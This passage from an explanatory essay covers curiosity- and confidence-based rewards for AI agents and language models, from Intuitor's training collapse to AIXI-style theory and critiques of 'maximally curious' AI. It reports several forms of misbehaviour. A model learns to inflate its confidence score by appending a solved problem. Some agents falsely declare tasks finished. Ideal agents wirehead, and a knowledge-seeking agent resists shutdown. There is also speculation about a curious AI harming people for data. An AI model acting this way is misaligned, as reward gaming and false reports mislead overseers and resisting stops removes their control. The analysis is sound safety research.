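The bonus resembles the noisy-TV problem in that random text never stops being surprising. Averaged over answers of the same length, B is the entropy of the model's own output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model writing tokens at random would earn 16.6 bits per token indefinitely. But the model would be producing this noise rather than watching it, and the limit on the bonus keeps it from outweighing the reward for correctness. With a constant bonus, the model's entropy kept fluctuating and the benefit disappeared. This is a much milder failure than an agent abandoning everything else to watch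 static.

Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus based on disagreement among several estimates of whether an unfinished answer would turn out to be correct. With 16 estimates, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6 percent, and the disagreement shrank during training. The complaint about measuring the model's own output is weaker here, because the estimates are about whether an outside checker will mark the answer correct.

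### Paying for confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded the opposite in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, training models with their own confidence as the only reward. Their method, Intuitor, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal, and averages this over the answer. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 50 and 50 percent would score 0, and 90 and 10 percent would score 0.74 bits.

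The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved before and after training on mathematics.

| Training | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 |
| Reward for confidence | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 |

Rewarding the model for confidence worked almost as well in mathematics as rewarding it for correct answers, and better in programming, although the model received no feedback on whether its answers were right.

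He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, attribute such gains to *sharpening*, in which training strengthens preferences the model already has. They trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already favoured, whether or not that answer was correct. Sharpening helps when the model's confident answers are mostly correct.

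Rewarding a model's confidence can also help at first and do harm later. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example. A model makes a common mistake 80 percent of the time, answers correctly 19 percent of the time, and makes a rare mistake 1 percent of the time. It is least confident in the common mistake and most confident in the rare one. Rewarding confidence first shifts probability from the common mistake to the correct answer, and accuracy peaks at 51.5 percent. Probability then shifts to the rare mistake, and accuracy falls towards zero while confidence keeps rising.

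This also happened in real training. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, its accuracy fell from 73.4 percent after 30 steps to zero after 80, while measured confidence rose from 55.0 to 61.5. A study by He and colleagues compared five rewards for confidence or for agreement among answers, and nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided collapse over 600 steps, perhaps because it changed the model's general behaviour less.

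Zhao and colleagues had reported that Intuitor was stable as long as the confidence score came from the model being trained rather than from a frozen copy. When a frozen copy did the scoring, the model learned by about step 100 to inflate its score by adding an easy, already solved problem to its answer. The later collapses show that updating the scoring model is not always enough to keep training stable. The learning rate also matters, since Zhao and colleagues had to lower it to keep a larger model from getting worse.

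As a remedy, Lu and colleagues compare confidence across different parts of an answer and reward only answers that beat most of the others on most parts. Their final Qwen3-1.7B model averaged 45.3 percent on 12 sets of problems, compared with 43.5 percent for the best version trained with Intuitor.

Rewarding low entropy directly produces the closest parallel to the dark room. When Zhao and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model soon wrote the same character over and over, whatever the question, making its output perfectly predictable and useless. But the model had not sought out more predictable inputs. It still received a new question each time, and its reward depended on its answer rather than on anything it observed. The collapse also came from a few updates to the model's weights during training, so it is little evidence of how long a trained agent will stay with a stimulus.

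Developers often limit such drift by penalising the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. The penalty works a little like the built-in expectations in Friston's reply to the dark-room problem, because it discourages strange but predictable output. Intuitor's programming score was 15.3 percent with the penalty and 8.1 percent without it.

The two opposite rewards can both help because they solve different problems, and each is useful only while the model still lacks what that reward encourages. Dai and colleagues rewarded surprise to keep a model from settling too early on one way of answering, and used a separate reward to reinforce correct answers. Zhao and colleagues rewarded confidence to bring out what a model already knew. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) combines a reward for consistent reasoning with a bonus for unlikely steps, because its method depends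 on comparing varied answers.

### An agent that predicts its own progress

Learning progress gives a language-model agent a reason to move on once it has mastered something. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) used it to choose which goals an agent should practise. The agent acts in Little-Zoo, a world described entirely in text, where it can pick up objects, grow plants with water, and raise animals with food. Of the agent's 25,000 goals, 80 percent were impossible because the scene lacked something it needed, and only 0.1 percent involved raising carnivores, the hardest task.

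Measuring progress on each goal separately would take far too long. Over 500,000 attempts, an agent that chose at random would try each goal about 20 times. MAGELLAN instead uses a language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the description of the goal. Its measure of progress is

|predicted success now − predicted success some time ago|.

If the prediction for growing one plant rises from 0.2 to 0.5, that goal scores 0.3, and the scores of similar goals rise too. Because the score is the absolute value of the change, the agent also returns to skills that it is forgetting. The agent picks goals in proportion to their scores, but makes at least 20 percent of its choices at random so that it can discover new opportunities.

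MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help that reached 90 percent success on every type of achievable goal. A method that measured progress separately for each goal never mastered the carnivore goals. An agent given the correct grouping of goals by experts learned faster than MAGELLAN, mainly because it could dismiss all the impossible goals at once. MAGELLAN predicted success on unfamiliar goals with an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the expert grouping.

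This shows that learning progress can direct a language-model agent through a large set of tasks, most of them impossible. But an impossible goal is more predictable than a noisy television, because the agent fails every time and can soon predict the failure. A better test of how the agent handles noise would include goals at which it succeeds or fails at random. Gaven and colleagues also used a very small model, with 248 million parameters, and advise against generalising to real-world settings. Their agent acts to learn and keeps what it learns in its weights. However, it predicts its own success rather than how the world responds in detail, and its designers supplied the goals.

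### What agents do after reaching something

Most agents in use have no such drive, but researchers have measured whether agents engage with what they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete and deliberately obvious solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. They recorded separately how often an agent came across the solution and how often it then opened or used it.

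On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79 to 81 percent of runs but used it in only 37 to 50 percent. On AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, the model gpt-oss-120b saw a command described as giving the complete solution in 97.5 percent of runs and called it in 0.5 percent. With more reasoning, the same model used 46 percent of the solutions it discovered on Terminal-Bench, up from 18 percent. On software problems, giving agents a special editing tool made them less likely to use a solution but raised their success rate. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with more tools fall back on learned routines.

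These results show that agents often ignore useful surprises. They are weaker evidence about an intrinsic drive, because an agent may open a solution only to finish the task, or leave it alone because training has discouraged cheating.

Other agents get stuck in loops, which *DeLoop* (2026) defines as repeated tool calls that return the same observation. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model made an identical call at least three times in a row in 12.4 percent of its runs, and another did so in 28.9 percent. In *TIDE* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a loop rate of 32 percent in a simple navigation game, while the largest models rarely looped.

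An agent stuck in a loop isn't necessarily minimising surprise, though it looks that way from outside because the agent keeps producing an observation that it should now be able to predict. *TIDE* describes agents repeating actions that have already failed, and links this to overconfidence. An agent that repeats a failed command because it still expects the command to work is predicting badly. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), agents looped less and succeeded more when there was moderate noise in what they perceived. This doesn't show that the noise attracted them, since it may have just broken up a repetitive context.

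Agents also give up too soon. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle long tasks on behalf of patients, 71 percent of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still undone. Only 219 runs reached the action limit. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent that proposed a hypothesis and stopped after four turns without running any experiments. An agent that seeks learning progress would not have stopped there, because it still had much to learn.

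The set-up strongly affects when an agent stops. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with a permanent obstacle. In one setting, 20.1 percent of runs ended within ten steps of the agent having enough evidence that the obstacle was permanent, and 33.5 percent continued to the limit of 80 steps. In the other setting, 45.3 percent ended within ten steps and 6.6 percent continued to the limit.

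Even successful agents tend to stay on a task after solving it. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that a median of 35 to 60 percent of a coding agent's steps came after its first correct fix. The agent can't see whether its fix passes the benchmark, so some of these steps may be sensible checks, but in some runs the agent later broke the fix.

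## Getting stuck and never stopping: theorems, arguments and remedies

Some agents in the earlier experiments got stuck because they were not capable enough. Curiosity-Critic's agent, for example, spent time among random dots partly because its critic misjudged the noise. A more capable agent would make fewer such mistakes. Theorists have examined whether greater ability would solve the problem by studying ideal agents with unlimited computing power, because if such an agent still gets stuck, its goal is at fault.

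The usual starting point is AIXI, a model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives shorter programs a higher initial probability. It updates these probabilities as it observes the world and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

### A device for self-deception

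Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined giving four ideal agents a *delusion box*, a device between the world and an agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to pass observations on unchanged or to replace them with anything it likes. The box stands for any way a capable agent might tamper with its own inputs, such as holding a photograph in front of its camera.

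One of the four, the prediction-seeking agent, earns a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It will use the box, because the world is complicated and the agent would have to make many mistakes while learning to predict it. Working out that it has a box takes far less knowledge, and it can then program the box to show red forever and never be wrong again. This is the dark-room problem, except that the agent doesn't have to find a dark room.

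Two of the other agents also deceive themselves. The reward-seeker sets its reward signal to the maximum, and the goal-seeker shows itself the goal. Ring and Orseau calculate that the reward-seeker will do this, at the latest, once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it could earn without tampering. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. Researchers call such tampering *wireheading*. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the term to experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food.

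The fourth agent seeks knowledge. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, had introduced it as an agent that needs no teacher because its only goal is to explore its world. It tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. In Ring and Orseau's version, its utility is

u = −ρ(h),

where ρ(h) is the probability that its initial beliefs gave to everything it has observed. Four looks at the patterned display B, with its 16 equally likely patterns, reduce ρ(h) from 1 to 1/16. If the agent instead programs the box to show red, it already knows what it will see, so ρ(h) stays at 1 however long it looks. The box can only return what the agent put into it, and the agent has no reason to keep using it.

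Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with supporting arguments, and most are not theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker strictly applies only to a version that already has full knowledge of the world when it plans, though they expect the learning version to end up behaving the same way.

An agent can also avoid a delusion box without being curious. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes defining an agent's goal over its model of the world instead of over its observations. An agent whose goal is a clean floor then gains nothing by showing itself a picture of one. This approach requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent without one has simpler problems, since it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer.

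### Unlimited intelligence and random noise

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for artificial general intelligence. But in their analysis every possible world is deterministic, so an agent can be surprised only by something it doesn't yet know. In a world with real randomness, ρ(h) also falls with every random event. Ten looks at B reduce it to 1/16, while ten flips at the coin display C reduce it to 1/1,024. A display that picks one of 1,024 pictures at random reduces it as much in one look.

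The agent that resists the delusion box therefore gets stuck on the noisy television, even with unlimited computing power. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this by changing the utility to information gain. They show that the resulting agent does not treat noise as information, learns to predict the results of actions it never takes, and avoids actions that lead to traps it could not escape.

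*AIXIjs* (2017) tested approximations of these agents in a grid with a source of random signals next to the starting point. The two that sought improbable observations watched the noise without stopping, while the one that sought information gain ignored it and explored.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes a less artificial trap. Its grid contained a dispenser that gave out rewards at random. Once the agents had located it, the rewards were the only thing they could not predict. The agents that sought improbable observations stayed beside the dispenser, although they did not value the rewards. The agent that sought information gain wandered at random, like Gruaz and colleagues' agents, because it had nothing left to learn. When this agent started with less knowledge of the grid, it moved past the dispenser and had seen over 90 percent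 of the grid after 440 steps.

### The price of exploring enough

Information gain deals with noise and self-deception, but it doesn't make exploration safe. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, in a dangerous enough world, an agent that explores enough to be sure of doing well in the long run will end up destroyed or disabled.

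The long-run guarantee they consider is *strong asymptotic optimality*. Let V be the future reward that the agent can expect, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V* be the most that any agent could expect from the same position. The guarantee is that, in every world a computer could simulate,

V* − V → 0

with probability 1. This demands less than it seems to. An agent that has fallen into a pit satisfies it by doing as well as anyone could in the pit.

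The theorem also needs a "No Heaven" assumption, which is that no course of action in the actual world leads to nearly maximal reward for ever. Suppose the agent has pressed a red button 50 times and then never presses it again. The proof goes as follows:

1. There is a possible world that has matched the actual one so far, but in which the next press brings maximal reward for ever. Nothing the agent has seen rules this world out.
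2. If the agent were in that world, it would fall short of the best possible result for as long as it left the button alone. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent has to press again.
3. The same argument applies after 51 presses, after 52, and so on. The agent presses the button infinitely often.
4. If each press has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n presses is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero.

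If each press carries a one in a thousand risk of destruction, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 presses and a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000. It avoids eventual destruction only if it stops getting chances to press. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it no longer gets recognisable chances to destroy itself, because in the real world such an agent has probably lost the power to do much else.

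Exploring less and less often doesn't remove the danger. An agent that presses the button with probability 1/n at step n will press it about 7 times in the first thousand steps and about 7 more in the next 999,000, but the expected total still grows without limit.

Seeking information gain doesn't remove the danger either. Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores more when it expects to learn more, and it is one of the agents that meet the guarantee. Orseau and colleagues, however, found that a knowledge-seeker avoids inescapable traps. The two results are probably compatible, because an agent can avoid a trap only if it has some reason to expect one, and it will still enter a trap that looks like a promising experiment.

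Weakening the assumptions helps to different degrees. An agent could stop exploring if the world offered near-maximal reward for ever and the agent could recognise this, though Inq and the other known agents with the guarantee would still try everything. An agent that only has to approach the best result on average over time is still destroyed, unless opportunities for destruction become rare.

Giving up the guarantee helps much more. AIXI doesn't have it, and may stop exploring for good reasons. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that can take a safe action with a reward of 0.5 or a gamble that gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. If the agent starts with a 50% probability that the gamble will give 0 forever, gambling at the first step is worth at least 0.5875, so it tries it. If it gambles at step 100 and gets 0, that probability rises to 102/103.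 Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent sticks with the safe action, even though it may be missing higher rewards.

The theorem is best read as a warning about what designers should aim for, since many reinforcement learning methods rely on the assumption that every mistake can be put right. It doesn't predict when disaster will come, and a real agent might do useful work for centuries first. Designers also don't need to build an agent that meets the guarantee.

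### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough, it lets a mentor choose the next action. Otherwise it takes the action that seems best. They prove that it defers to the mentor less and less often and does at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

The experiment placed Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 percent of steps and earned more reward than the mentor, while Inq and two other agents with long-run guarantees explored until they fell into traps. But a human mentor will rarely know where every trap is. The proof also covers only exploration, so Mentee could still destroy itself by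 doing something it wrongly believed to be safe.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to worlds where the agent never meets exactly the same situation twice. It starts from a choice between two untried actions, one leading to heaven and the other to hell. The agent can't tell them apart, but a mentor can show it which one to take. The paper's agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what it has learned in similar ones. Both its average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking tend to zero.

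Progress can be very slow if situations differ in many ways. The bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions in which situations vary. With ten dimensions, taking a thousand times as many steps lowers the bound on the average shortfall per step by only about 27 percent.

### Would a maximally curious AI keep us?

When Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, he proposed making AI safe by making it "maximally curious". He argued that an AI that tried to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because the universe is more interesting with people in it. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly.

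Whether Musk's claim holds depends on the kind of curiosity. An agent that counts visits would give each Martian pebble as much attention as each person. An agent that seeks prediction error would prefer static to both. Agents that seek learning progress or information gain come closest to what Musk has in mind, since people are complicated but partly learnable. But these agents would stay interested in people only as long as people offered more to learn than anything else within reach.

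Schmidhuber accepts this limit. The headline of The Hindu's article *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* gives the optimistic half of his view. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he adds that AIs will be fascinated by life at first, will lose interest once they understand it, and will then find others of their own kind more informative. The learning-progress account predicts this. But an agent that has lost interest in a display has no reason to protect it, and might take it apart for its components.

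People might stay interesting if they kept changing in ways the agent could learn, like partner D, whose habits change. That would give the agent a reason to keep people around, but also a reason to provoke changes. Alexander suggests that the agent might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Suppose the agent is 99 percent sure how a prosperous town will behave next year, but considers two responses to a famine equally likely. Watching the prosperous town would provide 0.08 bits on average and causing the famine would provide a full bit, and information gain doesn't take into account how the people fare.

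Alexander's other objections apply to different drives:

- *Noise.* Random noise may be more complex than people, so the AI might replace people with it. This is a problem for an error-seeker but not for Orseau and colleagues' agent. Alexander expects most formal definitions of curiosity to have some dull extreme, though, and for information gain it would be whatever supplies learnable patterns fastest.
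- *An empty solar system.* An AI that wants to know the position of every atom could destroy the solar system, leaving nothing to be unsure about. This is a reward for low uncertainty, which an agent can earn by removing the stimulus, like the robot that switches off its toy. An agent rewarded for learning how the world works would gain nothing from it.
- *Simulations.* Studying simulated people may be cheaper than keeping real ones. An ideal agent learns nothing by running a program it already understands, just as it learns nothing from the delusion box. But a real agent with limited computing power does learn from running programs, and might need living people only to check the results.

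*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that happy, free people are an inefficient way to produce truths. This is the hardest objection for Musk's plan because it applies however curiosity is defined. Even if people were the most interesting thing in the universe, the agent would arrange their lives to suit its research.

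Alexander also doubts that anyone could install the intended kind of curiosity. Developers would reward an AI for acting curious, and many different drives produce the same behaviour during training. Similarly, on a small scale, very different rewards brought the robots and simulated infants to the same toys.

### Boredom as a means and as an end

Yudkowsky distinguishes exploring as a means to something else from valuing variety for its own sake. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to explore as a means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that free information never takes away an option, because the agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway.

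Suppose an agent will eat 100 dinners. It knows one dish, worth 0.6, and could try another that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. Trying the new dish once loses 0.1 on average, but half the time the agent then gains 0.4 on each of the remaining 99 evenings, for an average gain of 19.8. So it tries the new dish. Afterwards it eats the better of the two every night without tiring of it.

Most people would want a change even if they knew exactly how good both dishes were. Yudkowsky regards this boredom as an important human value, and warns that an AI without it might fill the future with repetitions of one highly optimised experience. Giving the AI more curiosity as a means of finding the best dish would not help, since that curiosity ends once the AI has found it.

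An agent can also seek truth as a means or as an end. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* contrasts people who want truths in order to make useful predictions with a child who loves dinosaurs. Curiosity as a means is safer for a machine that does a job, because it stops when further information is no longer worth gathering. An agent that values variety for its own sake has no such stopping point. If the aim is for people to have varied lives, the agent has to care about variety in *their* experience, which a reward based on the agent's own observations doesn't measure.

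### Something to do when learning ends

A designer can stop a curious agent from wandering aimlessly by adding a preference that does not fade. PRIME used a preference for calm, and Gershman's mixture used the value of known goals. Suppose a progress-seeker can choose between display B and a charging dock worth 0.05 per step. It visits B 7 times and then stays at the dock, with nearly half of the error on B left. If the dock is worth only 0.005, the agent visits B 29 times and learns about 95 percent of what there is to learn.

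In both cases the agent stays at the dock permanently, so its lasting preference matters far more in the long run than its curiosity. Empowerment would be a risky choice for that preference. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) finds that an agent with an intrinsic drive towards control often seeks power, even if it needs no power for any further goal.

The preference also has to reward the right thing. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines an agent that earns reward by washing dirty clothes, so it soils clean ones to wash them again. Chen likens this to a dark room because the agent has found a source of high reward and stays with it. But this agent keeps creating work for itself, whereas an agent in a dark room changes nothing. It is more like the agent that forgets and relearns the lamp for ever, and the same correction works. If washing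 a shirt earns 1 point and soiling one loses 1 point, soiling a shirt and washing it again earns nothing.

Alternatively, the designer could reward the agent for every hour that all the clothes are clean. The agent would then stop washing once they were clean. But it could also earn the reward by locking the wardrobe so that nobody could wear anything.

### Knowing what is enough

Satiation gives the agent a set point, above which more of something is no better or even worse. A simple version is

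r = −(x − target)²,

where x might be the temperature of a room. The set point should apply to something the agent is meant to achieve. As the coin display showed, a set point for surprise can keep an agent beside a source of noise.

Even a satiated agent may not stop, because it can never be sure it has reached the target. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for delivering exactly ten boxes, and each count has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. A second count that agrees with the first cuts the chance of error to about 0.01 percent, a third to about 0.0001 percent, and so on. If there is no penalty for counting, the agent always has a reason to count again. With a penalty of 0.001 points per count, it has a reason to make a second count but not a third.

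Today's language-model agents also have trouble judging when to stop, but for other reasons. Coding agents often keep working after a correct fix, and agents on long tasks often declare themselves finished too early. Tests of these failures show whether an agent recognises a completed task. Holding a quantity near a target for months, with nothing to gain from exceeding it, is a different ability, and an agent could be good at one and bad at the other.

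### Budgets and outside stops

Penalising exploration makes an agent stop if its reward fades, as learning progress does, but an error-seeker at the coin display will accept the penalty and stay. A fixed limit on visits stops any agent and so limits the waste, but it doesn't improve what the agent learns. Given 50 visits, the error-seeker in the three-stimulus room would use 2 on the lamp and 14 on the pattern, and waste the other 34 on the coin.

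Budgets are more useful against danger. If each risky experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, ten experiments carry a total risk of about 1 percent. But an agent that stops after ten loses the long-run guarantee in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, since the eleventh experiment might have been the one that succeeded. All copies of the agent must also share one budget, because a thousand copies running ten experiments each would almost certainly cause a disaster.

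The last safeguard is a person who can stop the agent, which is partly why Alexander argues for AI that follows orders. If Musk ordered such an AI to be curious and it began dissecting people, he could tell it to stop. An AI built to be curious above all else would have no reason to obey him.

Ring and Orseau's analysis supports this worry. In the second half of their paper, the environment can rewrite the agent's program. The knowledge-seeker still doesn't deceive itself, but it has to prevent such changes to keep learning, so the drive that keeps it from self-deception also makes it harder to switch off. If it expects to learn another 20 bits, being stopped would deprive it of those 20 bits, so it would resist most strongly when it had the most left to learn. The agent must therefore be unable to interfere with an outside stop, or it needs some other goal that makes it accept being stopped.

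The table matches each problem with a change that addresses it and the risk that the change brings.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Change to make | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with random signals | Reward for error | Reward learning progress or information gain | Gives up on things that are slow to learn |
| Falsifies or simplifies what it observes | Reward for low error | Reward learning how the world works | Harmful experiments, resistance to being stopped |
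| Undoes its work and repeats it | Reward for improvement with no penalty for the reverse | Subtract points for making things worse | Stops people from using what it has finished |
| Wanders once it has learned everything | No goal except curiosity | Add a lasting preference | The preference controls all later behaviour |
| Carries on past "enough" | Unlimited reward, or free checking | Set a target and charge for each check | Stops too early |
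| Keeps trying dangerous actions | Exploration without limit | Set a shared budget or require a mentor | Misses the best option, or copies the mentor's mistakes |
| Ignores a request to stop | Stopping would cost it reward | Keep the stop out of its reach | A capable agent may find a way to reach it |
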